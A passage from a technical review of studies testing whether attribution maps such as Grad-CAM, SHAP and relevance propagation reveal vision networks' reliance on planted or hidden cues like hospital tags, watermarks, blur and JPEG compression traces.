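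Their practical advice still holds despite this objection. Before analysing the real network, a developer should train one that is guaranteed to use a known feature and check that the planned method finds it. A method that fails this test is unlikely to do better on an unknown cue. Passing is weaker evidence that the method will find an unknown cue, because the developer chose the artifact used in the test.

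### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo and colleagues considered a developer who has a finished network and does not know what might be wrong with it. They used X-rays of hands sorted into five age groups, X-rays of knees sorted into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added an artifact to the training images of one class and left the labels unchanged. The artifact was a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. For example, they put the tag "MGH" on the hand X-rays of children before puberty.

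A spurious score measured whether a network had picked up the artifact. Among images that lack the artifact and that the network does not assign to the marked class, the score is the proportion that switch to that class when the artifact is added. A network counted as spurious if its score was above 0.85 for any artifact, and as normal if its score stayed below 0.1 for all three artifacts and all classes.

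The score shows that the tag is enough to change most decisions, but the network may still use the bones when the tag is present, because the images keep their real labels, which the bones still predict. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless define the correct map as one that marks only the artifact, so if a network uses both the tag and the finger joints, a map that correctly marks both loses points.

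They then compared maps in three ways:

- The known-signal measure compares a spurious network's map of an image with the artifact to the ideal map that marks only the artifact. High values are good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the maps of a spurious and a normal network for an image without the artifact. High values are bad, because a developer with only clean images would see nothing unusual.
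- The false-alarm measure compares the maps of a normal and a spurious network for an image with the artifact. High values are again bad, because the map looks the same whether or not the network uses the artifact.

The comparisons used the structural similarity index (SSIM), a standard measure of how alike two pictures look, where 1 means identical. Adebayo and colleagues counted 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They tested the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that passes only positive signals back to the pixels. The table gives the lowest and highest values among the four methods.

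| Task | Artifact | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | Tag | 0.65–0.81 | 0.35–0.75 | 0.51–0.68 |
| Hand X-rays | Blur | 0.13–0.21 | 0.24–0.64 | 0.47–0.51 |
| Knee X-rays | Tag | 0.47–0.76 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.45–0.69 |
| Knee X-rays | Blur | 0.13–0.31 | 0.22–0.67 | 0.33–0.58 |
| Dogs | Tag | 0.71–0.88 | 0.39–0.64 | 0.59–0.73 |
| Dogs | Blur | 0.29–0.35 | 0.33–0.71 | 0.47–0.73 |

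On tagged images, the maps of spurious networks looked moderately or very similar to the ideal map in most cases. On blurred images, the similarity was weak or absent. Guided Backpropagation has the highest value in almost every cell, including those where a high value is undesirable. Earlier work had found that methods of this kind hardly depend on a network's upper layers, which would explain why Guided Backpropagation produces similar maps for both kinds of network.

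The false alarms cast doubt on the good results for the tag. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps of normal networks with the ideal map for the tag, which these networks don't use. For dogs the similarity was 0.73 to 0.81, about as high as for the spurious networks. With the plain gradient the normal networks even came out ahead, at 0.76 against 0.71. A developer who sees colour on the tag can't conclude from it that the network relies on the tag. (A tag is a conspicuous object, and Clark and colleagues planted a translucent watermark to find out how much of the attribution is due to conspicuousness.)

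The cause-for-concern values are low for every method except Guided Backpropagation, which means that spurious and normal networks produced rather different maps of the same clean image. Low values are favorable by the paper's definition, but they are harder to interpret because the tables don't compare normal networks with each other. Two networks trained from different random starts may disagree just as much when neither uses an artifact. A developer with a single network also has no normal network to compare it with. In the accompanying user study, participants who hadn't heard about the artifact did not reliably reject the spurious networks.

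### What image similarity leaves out

The blur figures come from one appendix table, and a second appendix table conflicts with it. The second table lists "SISM-GT", which, like the known-signal measure, appears to be the similarity between a spurious network's map and the ideal map. For blurred hand X-rays, SISM-GT is between 0.49 and 0.92, while the known-signal measure is between 0.13 and 0.21. The two tables roughly agree for the tag. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the hand results for blur are less certain than they appear in the table above.

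Even without this discrepancy, SSIM tends to give dark maps higher scores for the tag than for the blur. In its usual form it compares two pictures in small windows and averages the results, and a window that is black in both pictures gets a perfect 1. An entirely black map is useless, but it scores well above 0.9 if the ideal map marks a tag covering 2 per cent of the image, because nearly all windows are black in both. It scores about 0.3 if the ideal map marks a background covering 70 per cent. Real maps are not entirely black, but many are mostly dark, so some of the drop from tag to blur may come from the size of the marked region.

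Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, found a similar problem using artificial heatmaps for a network that relies on a vertical stripe. Ideal heatmaps got a known-signal value of 1.000, and heatmaps of noise got 0.965. Adebayo and colleagues report practically zero similarity between two images of random noise, so the result must depend a good deal on how the maps are scaled and what they are compared with. Attr% doesn't have this weakness, because the score of a random map is known and serves as a baseline.

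None of this shows that the maps find blur. Zhou and colleagues used a different measure and labels that forced the network to use the artifact, and they too found no method that worked across artifacts. The agreement between the two papers is better evidence than the SSIM values alone.

### Concepts and training images

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two kinds of explanation that aren't maps. One is concept activation, for which they used a method called TCAV. It tests whether a concept chosen by the user affects the network's score for a class. The user collects images that show the concept, such as hands with a tag. A linear classifier learns to separate the network's internal activations for these images from those for other images, which gives a direction in activation space. TCAV then measures how much the class score rises when activations move in that direction.

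When the concept was the tag or the stripes, TCAV revealed the spurious networks and raised fewer false alarms than the maps did. It did poorly with blur even when blur was the concept. When the user tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist or particular finger joints, the scores of spurious and normal networks did not differ detectably. Software can propose candidate concepts by cutting images into segments, so that the user doesn't have to choose them. In the study, however, segmentation isolated the tag in only 25 per cent of the images, and it didn't work for stripes or blur.

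Training-point ranking estimates which training images most influenced a decision. When a test image had an artifact, even blur, the rankings for spurious networks had more images with the same artifact near the top. All these images also belong to the marked class. A common quality check counts how many top-ranked images share the test image's class, so the spurious network passes it with a better score than before. To notice the problem, someone has to pick a test image with the artifact and then see what the top-ranked images have in common. This is feasible for a tag but harder for blur, because the blurred images just look like slightly soft photographs.

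*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) combines the ranking of training images by influence with pixel maps. The experiment planted a patch in training images and then examined a misclassified test image that had no patch. Grad-CAM on the test image therefore could not show the patch. Maps of the influential training images highlighted it, and more strongly as the network came to depend on it. The method can thus reveal a cue that is absent from the test image, but the viewer still has to recognise what the map highlights, which is easy with a patch.

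### A trained reader

Cardozo and colleagues dispute the conclusion that maps are ineffective. They argue that the maps contain plenty of information about spurious cues, but people can't see it. To measure this information, they replaced the human viewer with a classifier. They trained 100 networks that relied on an artifact and 100 that did not, and made heatmaps for both groups with Integrated Gradients. The classifier learned from the heatmaps of 70 networks in each group to tell which group a heatmap came from. Its accuracy on heatmaps from the remaining 60 networks is the Explainer Divergence Score, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

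The images were simple computer-generated shapes from two collections, dSprites and 3dshapes. The artifacts were a small square in a corner, a vertical stripe, and Gaussian noise on every pixel. On dSprites, the scores were 0.799 for the square, 0.831 for the stripe and 0.717 for the noise. On 3dshapes, they were 1.00, 0.996 and 0.987. The noise result is important here because neither Zhou nor Adebayo had planted a cue that covered the whole image.

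It is unclear what the reader picks up. Ideal heatmaps that only point to the stripe gave a reader an accuracy of just 0.823. On images that had no stripe and belonged to the other class, these heatmaps looked the same for both groups, so the reader had to guess. On the same kind of image, the real heatmaps from 3dshapes let the reader identify the group at least 98 per cent of the time, although Cardozo and colleagues see nothing in them that a person could use. The reader must therefore have found some other difference, perhaps in the texture of the maps. This difference may be a sign of reliance on the artifact, or a by-product of training the two groups of networks on different images.

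The result refutes the claim that heatmaps contain no information about a cue, but it doesn't help a developer who has one network and no particular artifact in mind. Every reported score comes from a reader trained on 70 networks that relied on the same artifact it later had to detect. Anyone who could assemble such a training set would already know the artifact. They could add it to a few images and see how the output changes, which is the spurious score and needs only one network. A reader trained on squares and stripes that then recognised networks relying on noise would answer this objection convincingly. Until someone builds one, "unknown" in the paper's subtitle means that the reader was given no description of the artifact, only examples of networks that relied on it.

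### Segments and thin lines

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion about maps in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, a study of chest X-rays. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart and added an artifact to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100 per cent of the positive images. The artifacts were a hospital tag, thin bright vertical lines, and a slanted strip that covered the lower part of the image. They kept only test images on which the artifact flipped the network's decision, so they knew that the network relied on the artifact in each one. This avoids much of the ambiguity in the experiments of Adebayo and colleagues.

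Their main measure, confounder sensitivity, takes the 10 per cent of pixels with the highest attribution and asks what share of the artifact's pixels is among them. They also checked whether the map changes when the artifact goes away, as it should when the decision changes. SHAP found the tag extremely well but had trouble with the thin lines. Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation did poorly, and Guided Backpropagation gave similar scores whether or not the network relied on the artifact. The best balance came from Attri-Net, a network that first generates a map for each disease and then bases its diagnosis on these maps alone. (*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) also found, with a visible watermark on horse and zebra pictures, that attribution to the mark rose with the share of marked training images.)

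Sun and colleagues conclude that SHAP and Attri-Net are suitable for finding false reliance on spurious signals. All three of their artifacts are visible, so their results support this conclusion better for legible tags than for sensor noise. The thin lines were difficult even though they were visible, probably because this version of SHAP scores segments of the image. A small tag fits inside one segment, but a thin line runs through many segments that consist mostly of lung. No segment would fit a compression trace either, because it has no outline. Zhou and colleagues raise a similar worry about LIME, whose segmentation may overlook a faint artifact.

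A version of SHAP came out best among the methods for ordinary networks in each of two independent experiments, but the results can't be added up because the versions were different programs. Sun and colleagues used the one that works on segments, while Zhou and colleagues used GradientSHAP, which approximates Shapley values from gradients and gives each pixel its own score. Adebayo and colleagues tested neither.

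### Newer networks

Nearly all these networks are convolutional, and most belong to the ResNet family from 2015. Many current systems use vision transformers instead. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks of both kinds and found that a ranking of methods on convolutional networks doesn't reliably hold for transformers. Grad-CAM-type methods localised objects best on convolutional networks and most transformers when a map only had to hit the box around an object. Scoring the maps against exact object outlines showed that much of this advantage came from the leniency of the box test.

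*HiLRP* (2026) reports results for 14 methods and 10 network designs, and no existing method was reliable on all families of vision transformers. The paper also introduces a new method, which creates some conflict of interest. But its finding that Faithfulness Correlation, a popular test of faithfulness, barely distinguishes between methods agrees with that of Nishankar and colleagues. Neither comparison planted an artifact or showed that transformers hide shortcuts better than ResNets do. But their results mean that the 69 per cent for SHAP, or any other figure in this section, can't be assumed to hold for transformers.

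One experiment with planted artifacts includes a transformer, but it tests a remedy rather than detection. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) put pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and planted a coloured square, a background that matched the class, or a colour cast over the whole image. They trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, and tried to reduce the networks' reliance on the artifact during training. Some of their methods penalise attribution outside the clothing or push the attribution map to match its outline. Another trains the network on versions of the images that show only the clothing.

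The methods that worked on the maps raised agreement with the object's outline by up to 14 percentage points on average, but they raised accuracy on images where the artifact no longer matched the class by at most 1.6 points. Removing the surroundings raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points. The detailed figures are for the ResNet, and the transformer results showed the same pattern. Training a network until its maps fit the object therefore does not show that the shortcut is gone, and it makes the maps less useful as a warning.

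### Cues that cover the whole image

These experimental designs mostly avoid the problem of compression history. Zhou and colleagues require an artifact to change only part of the image, because otherwise there is no area where attribution would be wrong. JPEG compression changes practically the whole image, so the effective region is the whole image and every map scores 100 per cent, including random noise. On the measure of Sun and colleagues, even a perfect map scores 0.1, because the top 10 per cent of pixels can contain at most 10 per cent of an artifact that covers everything. An experimenter could limit the artifact to one region by compressing only the left half of each image, but a network might then learn to compare the two halves, which it can't do with a normal JPEG.

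For this reason, there is little evidence on whole-image cues. With the noise used by Cardozo and colleagues, the maps helped a program, not a person. Dembinsky and colleagues used a colour cast, which was among the artifacts that hurt the unguided networks most when it stopped matching the class, so the networks clearly used it. Training on the clothing alone helped less, and less consistently, than it did with the square, because the clothing also carries the colour cast. A map confined to the clothing would therefore not show whether a network recognises the garment or the colour cast.

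*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) includes a case where a conspicuous artifact drew attention away from a colour cast. The experimenters arranged microscope images of tissue from different hospitals so that the hospital, and with it the colour cast, correlated with the class. They used SpRAy, a method that makes heatmaps for many images and clusters them so that a person can look for groups in which the network classifies images in an odd way. A few images from one hospital also had a black bar across part of the picture, and by chance these were all in the same class. SpRAy grouped images by the black bar and missed the colour cast. The cluster reflected a real correlation in the data, but a developer who found it might well have removed the images with the bar and considered the problem solved.

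## Whether maps show what the model learned or what stands out in the picture

The best-known success of attribution maps is the discovery of a photographer's mark on horse pictures. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. One was a deep network, and the other was a Fisher-vector classifier, an older design that describes small patches by their brightness gradients and passes a summary to a linear model. The deep network was clearly better overall, but on horses the two had almost the same average precision (a measure of how well a classifier ranks pictures of a class above all others), at 81.6 and 80.5 per cent.

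Layer-wise relevance propagation suggested that the deep network and the Fisher-vector classifier recognised horses in different ways. The deep network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher-vector classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a copyright mark. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a mark, and the people who built the benchmark hadn't noticed.

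When the researchers then removed the mark, the Fisher-vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's output and map stayed practically the same. When they added the mark to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher-vector classifier predicted a horse.

The map showed the researchers where to look, and editing the pictures proved that the classifier relied on the text. Many people have since taken the case as evidence that maps reveal what a model has learned, but the map alone could not rule out that the corner lit up simply because it contained sharp text. The deep network's map is some evidence against this explanation because it did not highlight the same text, although the researchers used different propagation rules for the two classifiers. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) reports another deep network that did give the text high relevance. That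 network was trained on the 2007 pictures, whereas Lapuschkin and colleagues tuned theirs on the 2012 edition, so the two networks may have learned different things.

### Scrambled weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether maps depend on the model. They replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. A map that stays the same in both tests can't show what the network learned.

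The gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when the model's layers were randomized. Guided Backpropagation failed. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. The signs of their scores lost almost all resemblance to the original as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the absolute values stayed similar, and a bird was still visible in the map after several blocks of layers had been randomized. Both methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values, so the picture remains visible even when the gradient is noise. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an edge detector, which uses no model, produces pictures strikingly similar to some attribution maps.

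Researchers still use these tests. In *READ* (2026), a study of attribution for video, randomising the weights substantially changed every method's maps. But a control map that always marked the centre of the frame still got substantial localisation scores, because the annotated objects tend to be near the centre. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports that Grad-CAM maps from a scrambled network did not revert to the outlines of the hand, and concludes that the localisation comes from the learned weights.

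*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) is among the papers that criticize these randomization tests. The tests are also too easy to pass to show whether a map can reveal shortcuts. A scrambled network differs from a trained one in every respect, so a map can pass by changing in any way. To expose a shortcut, a map has to differ between two competent networks, only one of which uses the cue.

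### One watermark in three roles

Clark and colleagues made this comparison with 9,600 pictures of cats and dogs. They took a light, translucent logo with a line of text and prepared three versions of the data:

- Confounded: 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats have the watermark, so it is a clue to the class.
- Balanced: half of each class has it, so by itself it says nothing about the class.
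- No watermark: none of the pictures has it.

For each version, they trained convolutional networks from five random starts on each of five data splits, and tested each network on all three kinds of test set. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is chance level.

| Training data | Confounded test | Balanced test | No-watermark test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
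| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the first row had clearly learned the shortcut. They did worse on balanced pictures than on pictures without a watermark, probably because AUC depends only on how the pictures rank against each other. If no picture has the watermark, all of them lose the same clue, whereas in the balanced set the watermark raises the "dog" score of half the cat pictures.

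The experimenters then made two versions of every test picture, one with the watermark and one without, and computed maps with Deconvolution (a relative of Guided Backpropagation), Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and two variants of relevance propagation, LRP-ε and LRP-αβ. As controls they used an edge filter and the raw picture itself. Their measure was the relative importance of the watermark,

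RIW = (mean of |sᵢ| over the watermark's pixels) / (mean of |sᵢ| over the whole image)

where sᵢ is again the score of pixel i. A value of 2 means that a watermark pixel gets twice the average score. They set out five hypotheses about what drives this number:

- Informativeness: the value is high only where the watermark was a clue to the class. Searching for shortcuts with maps depends on this being true.
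- Suppression: it is also high for balanced networks, which may use the watermark as a suppressor variable.
- Novelty: it is high mainly for networks that never saw the watermark in training.
- Salience: it is high whenever the watermark is in the test picture, whatever the network learned.
- None of these, or several at once.

The results fit salience best. These are the average values for cat pictures with the watermark:

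| Map | Confounded | Balanced | No watermark in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge filter (no model) | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Raw picture (no model) | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

Without the watermark, the same area scored between 0.99 and 1.24 with all five attribution methods. The watermark always appeared in the same place, so its absence was a clue to "cat" for a confounded network. The maps barely showed this clue, much as in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, which is a further problem for the informativeness hypothesis. Placing the watermark at random gave similar results.

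Across all three kinds of network, whether the test picture contained the watermark explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in RIW, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been a clue to the class in training or had appeared equally often in each class explained 2 or 3 per cent.

### How much the role in training matters

The 3 per cent figure comes from comparing only confounded and balanced networks. When the comparison also includes networks that never saw a watermark, the training data explain 8 to 31 per cent of the variation, so training does affect the maps. But networks that could not have learned the shortcut get the highest scores, which is the opposite of what a developer would expect.

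The 3 per cent also pools pictures with and without the watermark, and the training can hardly make a difference where there is no watermark to highlight. For the watermarked pictures alone, a rough calculation from the published means and standard errors puts the share of variation explained by the watermark's role in training at roughly 10 to 20 per cent. With LRP-αβ, a cut-off halfway between 1.77 and 2.11 would put about seven in ten of the watermarked cat pictures on the correct side. But a developer would need both kinds of network to choose the cut-off, and a network that had never seen the watermark would score far above it.

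Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions depend mostly on the test picture and only a little on the model. Their accuracy table is a reason for caution, because the accuracy of networks trained without a watermark dropped from 0.90 to 0.85 when most of the dogs and few of the cats had one. The watermark therefore did affect these networks' output, apparently by making animals look more like cats. A map that highlights the watermark may then correctly describe what the network computes on that picture. It would still mislead a developer who reads it as a sign of shortcut learning, as the tags did in the false-alarm comparisons of the previous section.

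The link to the horse pictures is also weaker than the paper suggests. Clark and colleagues used LRP-αβ with the settings applied in 2019 to the deep network, whose map did not highlight the mark. The map that did highlight it came from the Fisher-vector classifier and used other rules, which spread relevance evenly over each patch. The new study undermines the general lesson people drew from the horse case, but it doesn't show that the original map was right by accident. It also covers only one small type of convolutional network, with the attribution software at its default settings.

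### Bright pixels and large numbers

One further experiment helps to separate the possible meanings of "salience". The researchers inverted how the software stores brightness, so that 1 stood for the darkest value and 0 for the lightest. The pictures look the same to a viewer, and the networks trained on them were about as accurate as before. But adding the watermark now lowered the relative importance of its area with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε. The same happened with Integrated Gradients, except in networks trained without watermarks, where there was no visible shift. Adding the watermark still raised the area's relative importance with Deconvolution and LRP-αβ.

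The first three methods all multiply by the pixel value, at least approximately, so they favour bright areas only when the software stores brightness as a large number. The watermark was equally conspicuous in both versions, but these methods responded to the size of the stored numbers, so "salience" is a slightly misleading word for them. The other two methods behaved more like the edge filter, which gives the same result for both versions.

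A second study in the same paper used lightness, a cue that covers the whole image. It took 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and stored each as hue, lightness and saturation channels. In the confounded version, half of the animal pictures were darker than normal and half of the vehicle pictures were lighter. In the balanced version, a quarter of each class was darker and a quarter lighter. The baseline version had no such changes. Networks trained on the confounded pictures relied heavily on the lightness cue, and their AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced pictures.

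An area score would be useless here, so the study compared the attribution given to the lightness channel with the average for all three channels. For four of the five methods, this value was higher for light pictures than for dark ones, whatever the network had learned. Both darkness and lightness were clues to the class for the confounded networks, so if these methods had tracked the shortcut, dark and light pictures should both have scored high.

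Deconvolution did show this pattern. Its values rose slightly for both darkened and lightened pictures in the confounded networks and showed no noticeable difference in the other networks. This is surprising, because theoretical work that Adebayo and colleagues cite suggests that Deconvolution mostly recovers parts of the input. The result is also of limited practical use, because a normal heatmap adds up the channels before anyone sees it, and a developer would have to suspect lightness before storing the pictures in a format that gives lightness its own channel.

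### From a bright logo to a faint trace

If maps mostly follow conspicuous structure, they should fail in two ways when the real cue is faint, by missing the cue and by highlighting something conspicuous that has nothing to do with the decision. The data above show the second failure, since a watermark unrelated to the class got 1.4 to 1.8 times the average score. The first is an inference, because Clark and colleagues didn't test a faint cue. Their watermark raised a mid-grey pixel from 0.5 to between 0.8 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and their changes in lightness were easy to see.

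The arithmetic of the methods makes the inference plausible. In gradient times input, a cue can raise a pixel's score by raising the pixel's value or by falling where the gradient is steep. Their watermark raised the value of a mid-grey pixel by 60 to 80 per cent. The invisible watermark from the earlier example, at one grey level, would raise it by less than 1 per cent, so any visible effect on the map would have to come from the gradient. A network that has learned a faint pattern may well have a steep gradient at those pixels, but the rest of the picture would then dominate the map, as the noise did in that example.

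In at least one case, maps picked up a cue with almost no structure. Lapuschkin and colleagues had to make their photographs square for the deep network, and filled the missing strips by repeating the pixels at the border. On aeroplane pictures the strips were mostly plain blue, and the network learned to treat them as a sign of an aeroplane. Filling the strips differently strongly affected its output. The relevance maps showed this cue, but the researchers had looked through maps for all 20 classes without noticing it. They found it only after their clustering method, SpRAy, had grouped the aeroplane pictures by the network's strategy.

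So maps can assign relevance to a plain area, and they don't always miss inconspicuous features. But the blue strips were a favourable case, because they had a definite place at the edge of the picture and anyone who knew about them could see them. Compression traces have neither advantage. Clark and colleagues call for new benchmarks whose informative features blend into the background, which would test the inference directly.

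### A watermark that climbs the ranking

*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025), the study of horse and zebra pictures mentioned earlier, found that attribution to a watermark follows what the network learned. Hinns and Martens put watermarks with varying text into random corners of zebra pictures and left the horse pictures clean. They varied the share of zebra pictures with a watermark, trained one network for each share, and made relevance maps for test pictures that all had a watermark. Another program divided each picture into named parts such as eyes, mane, hooves and watermark. Their method, Segment Attribution Tables, averages the relevance scores within each part, ranks the parts of each picture by this average and summarises the ranks over many pictures.

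The watermark stood out clearly in the ranking once 15 per cent of the zebras had one, but it had hardly affected accuracy by then. Even at a share of about 25 per cent, accuracy on test pictures with and without the watermark differed by only 3.6 percentage points. As the share rose further, the average rank changed little, from about 2.3 to 1.5, while the accuracy gap grew to 50 points. By then the network classified every picture with a watermark as a zebra and every other picture as a horse.

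The same paper compared two networks on photographs of activities such as climbing and diving. One was trained only on pictures of each activity in its typical surroundings. For the other, the researchers added pictures with different surroundings and varied the crops. The second network's maps gave more weight to the person in all three activities they examined, and generally less to rock and water, so these maps, too, changed with training in the expected direction.

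This result and that of Clark and colleagues can both be right, because the two studies measure different things. Clark's team removed the signs of the scores before averaging, while Hinns and Martens averaged first and removed the sign afterwards. Suppose a watermark has four pixels with scores of +3, −3, +3 and −3. The first procedure gives 3, as if the watermark were very important, and the second gives 0. If all four pixels score +1, both give 1. A network that has learned to associate the watermark with "zebra" should tend to produce scores that agree in sign, whereas one that only reacts to its sharp edges may produce a mixture. The scrambling tests are consistent with this, since the signs of Integrated Gradients scores changed with the weights much more than their absolute values did.

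A small change in score can also cause a large change in rank. If a dozen parts of a zebra have similar scores, a small increase in the watermark's score can move it above most of them, even though the same increase might explain only a few per cent of the variation in RIW.

The zebra study did not separate the watermark's familiarity from its informativeness, because both increased with the share of watermarked zebras and no group of networks had seen the watermark equally often on horses. Familiarity alone probably does not explain the rise, since networks in the cat and dog study that had seen the watermark gave it less attribution than networks that had not. But the curve is based on only one network for each share. The researchers also had to add "watermark" to the list of parts before it could appear in the ranking, and a list of zebra parts would not include an image's JPEG quality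 setting.

There appears to be no published reply to Clark and colleagues. Their code is public, so someone could average the signed scores over the watermark for their confounded and balanced networks. If the averages differed clearly between the two groups, the absolute values would have hidden much of what the maps contain. If the averages still overlapped, the rise in the zebra study would need another explanation.

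## Invisible cues found in photographs and medical scans

The experimenters in the last two sections knew what a network could have learned because they had added the tags, stripes and watermarks to the pictures themselves. When nobody has planted a trace, researchers must first discover that it exists. The two main studies of such traces in ordinary photographs tested whether a simple program could recover camera and file settings from a network's features, then changed the settings to see whether the network's answers changed. Neither study used heatmaps. Some medical studies did, but the heatmaps revealed little.

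### Reading file and camera settings from features

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 vision encoders in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*. An encoder converts an image into a few hundred to about two thousand numbers, called features, which other programs can compare to search or sort images. Some encoders were trained on photographs with class labels, and others, such as CLIP, were trained to match images with captions. A third group, including DINOv2, was trained without labels, mainly by matching altered versions of the same picture.

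To find out whether the features contain a setting such as JPEG quality, the researchers used a linear probe. The experimenter freezes the encoder, so that its weights no longer change, and trains only a small classifier on its features v:

score for setting k = wₖ · v + bₖ

The probe picks the setting with the highest score. It can only add up weighted features, so it does hardly any image analysis of its own. If it succeeds on new images, the features must already contain the setting in an easily accessible form.

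Ramos and colleagues recompressed ImageNet photographs with one of six JPEG settings (quality 75, 85 or 95, with or without chroma subsampling). With the best caption-trained encoders, the probe identified the setting more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent for guessing. It also exceeded 80 per cent for the amount of sharpening and of resizing. It was least accurate at identifying the interpolation method used for resizing, though still well above chance with the best encoders. Accuracy was generally lowest with encoders trained without labels.

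The researchers could not change which camera took an existing photograph, so to study camera settings they collected 356,459 Flickr pictures with Exif data, which the camera records in the image file. No photographer appeared in both the training and the test images. Because people photograph birds with long lenses, a probe could infer the focal length from the bird. To prevent this, the researchers covered the central 95 per cent of each picture, leaving a narrow frame from which the encoders could no longer recognise objects. From this frame, the probe identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20 per cent of the time with every caption-trained encoder, and more than 30 per cent with some. Random guessing among the nine manufacturers would be correct 11 per cent of the time.

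Accuracy was higher without the mask, so the subjects of the pictures probably contain some information about the camera. A frame of sky or stadium grass may still contain a little, but that information is unlikely to explain the whole result.

### When the trace changes the answer

To test whether a readable setting interferes with recognition, Ramos and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier. It compares the features of a test image with those of labelled training images and takes its answer from the most similar ones. For each test image, they arranged the settings of the training images in several ways:

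- All training images have the same setting as the test image.
- All training images have a different setting.
- Only training images of the correct class have the test image's setting.
- Only training images of the wrong classes have it.
- Each training image has a random setting.

A hypothetical example shows why the arrangement matters. Suppose two images gain 0.20 in similarity if they show the same class and 0.05 if they share a JPEG setting. In the first arrangement every training image gains the 0.05, and in the second none does, so the correct class leads by 0.20 in both. Its lead grows to 0.25 in the third and shrinks to 0.15 in the fourth.

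The measurements are consistent with this. Using a different setting for all training images, or a random one for each, usually lowered accuracy only slightly. The third and fourth arrangements changed it considerably for some encoders, especially those trained on captions. JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while interpolation mostly had none. Ordinary robustness tests would have missed most of the effect because, like the second arrangement, they give all the test images a treatment that the training images didn't have. The fourth arrangement is extreme, though, since no real dataset is arranged against one particular test image.

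Camera type needed another test, so the researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. The encoder gets one of the two pictures as a query and has to find the other in a collection. In the different-setting version, the wrong pictures in the collection come from the same type of camera as the correct one. In the same-setting version, they come from the same type as the query, so they all share its camera trace and the correct picture doesn't.

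All 47 encoders did worse in the same-setting version. An encoder that found the correct picture almost every time in the different-setting version could drop below 85 per cent. Both pictures in each pair show the same subject, so this is good evidence that the type of camera affects search results. But a recent smartphone and an old compact camera also differ in sharpness and colour rendering, which a viewer might notice with the two pictures side by side. Part of the effect may therefore come from visible differences that people have no reason to look for.

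### Compression settings that go with the class

Stojnić and colleagues asked why an encoder would retain such traces at all. Their explanation is that file and camera settings correlate with the content of the training images, so they help the network predict the label. They measured the correlation with Cramér's V, which compares the number of images in each combination of class and setting with the number expected if the two had nothing to do with each other:

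V = √(χ² / (n × (m − 1)))

Here χ² is the sum of (observed − expected)² / expected over all combinations of class and setting, n is the number of images, and m is the smaller of the number of classes and the number of settings. V is 0 if class and setting are independent and 1 if the association is as strong as possible. With two equally large classes and two settings, V is 0.1 if 55 per cent of one class and 45 per cent of the other have the first setting.

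For JPEG settings, V was 0.047 in ImageNet-1k, the usual version with 1,000 classes, and 0.067 in the larger ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,800. Both values are small, and chance probably accounts for part of each, because random differences between many classes also raise V above zero. If class and setting were independent, V² would average about (number of classes − 1) / (number of images). ImageNet-1k has about 1.28 million images and ImageNet-21k has 14 million, so chance alone would give a V of roughly 0.03 and 0.04, respectively. Subtracting the chance part of V² leaves a V of about 0.04 for ImageNet-1k and 0.05 for ImageNet-21k, so the association is still stronger in ImageNet-21k.

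Networks trained on ImageNet-21k also revealed more about file and camera settings than networks trained on ImageNet-1k, and the settings interfered more with their recognition of objects. This supports the explanation only weakly, because the datasets also differ in size and number of classes, and the training recipes differed slightly.

The retraining experiment mentioned earlier, which tied 22 JPEG settings to the ImageNet classes, is stronger evidence because the researchers controlled the correlation. The settings combined eleven quality levels between 75 and 95 with two kinds of chroma subsampling. Some images were given the setting tied to their class, and the rest got a random one. V is about equal to the share of images in the first group, so a share of 10 per cent gives a V of about 0.1.

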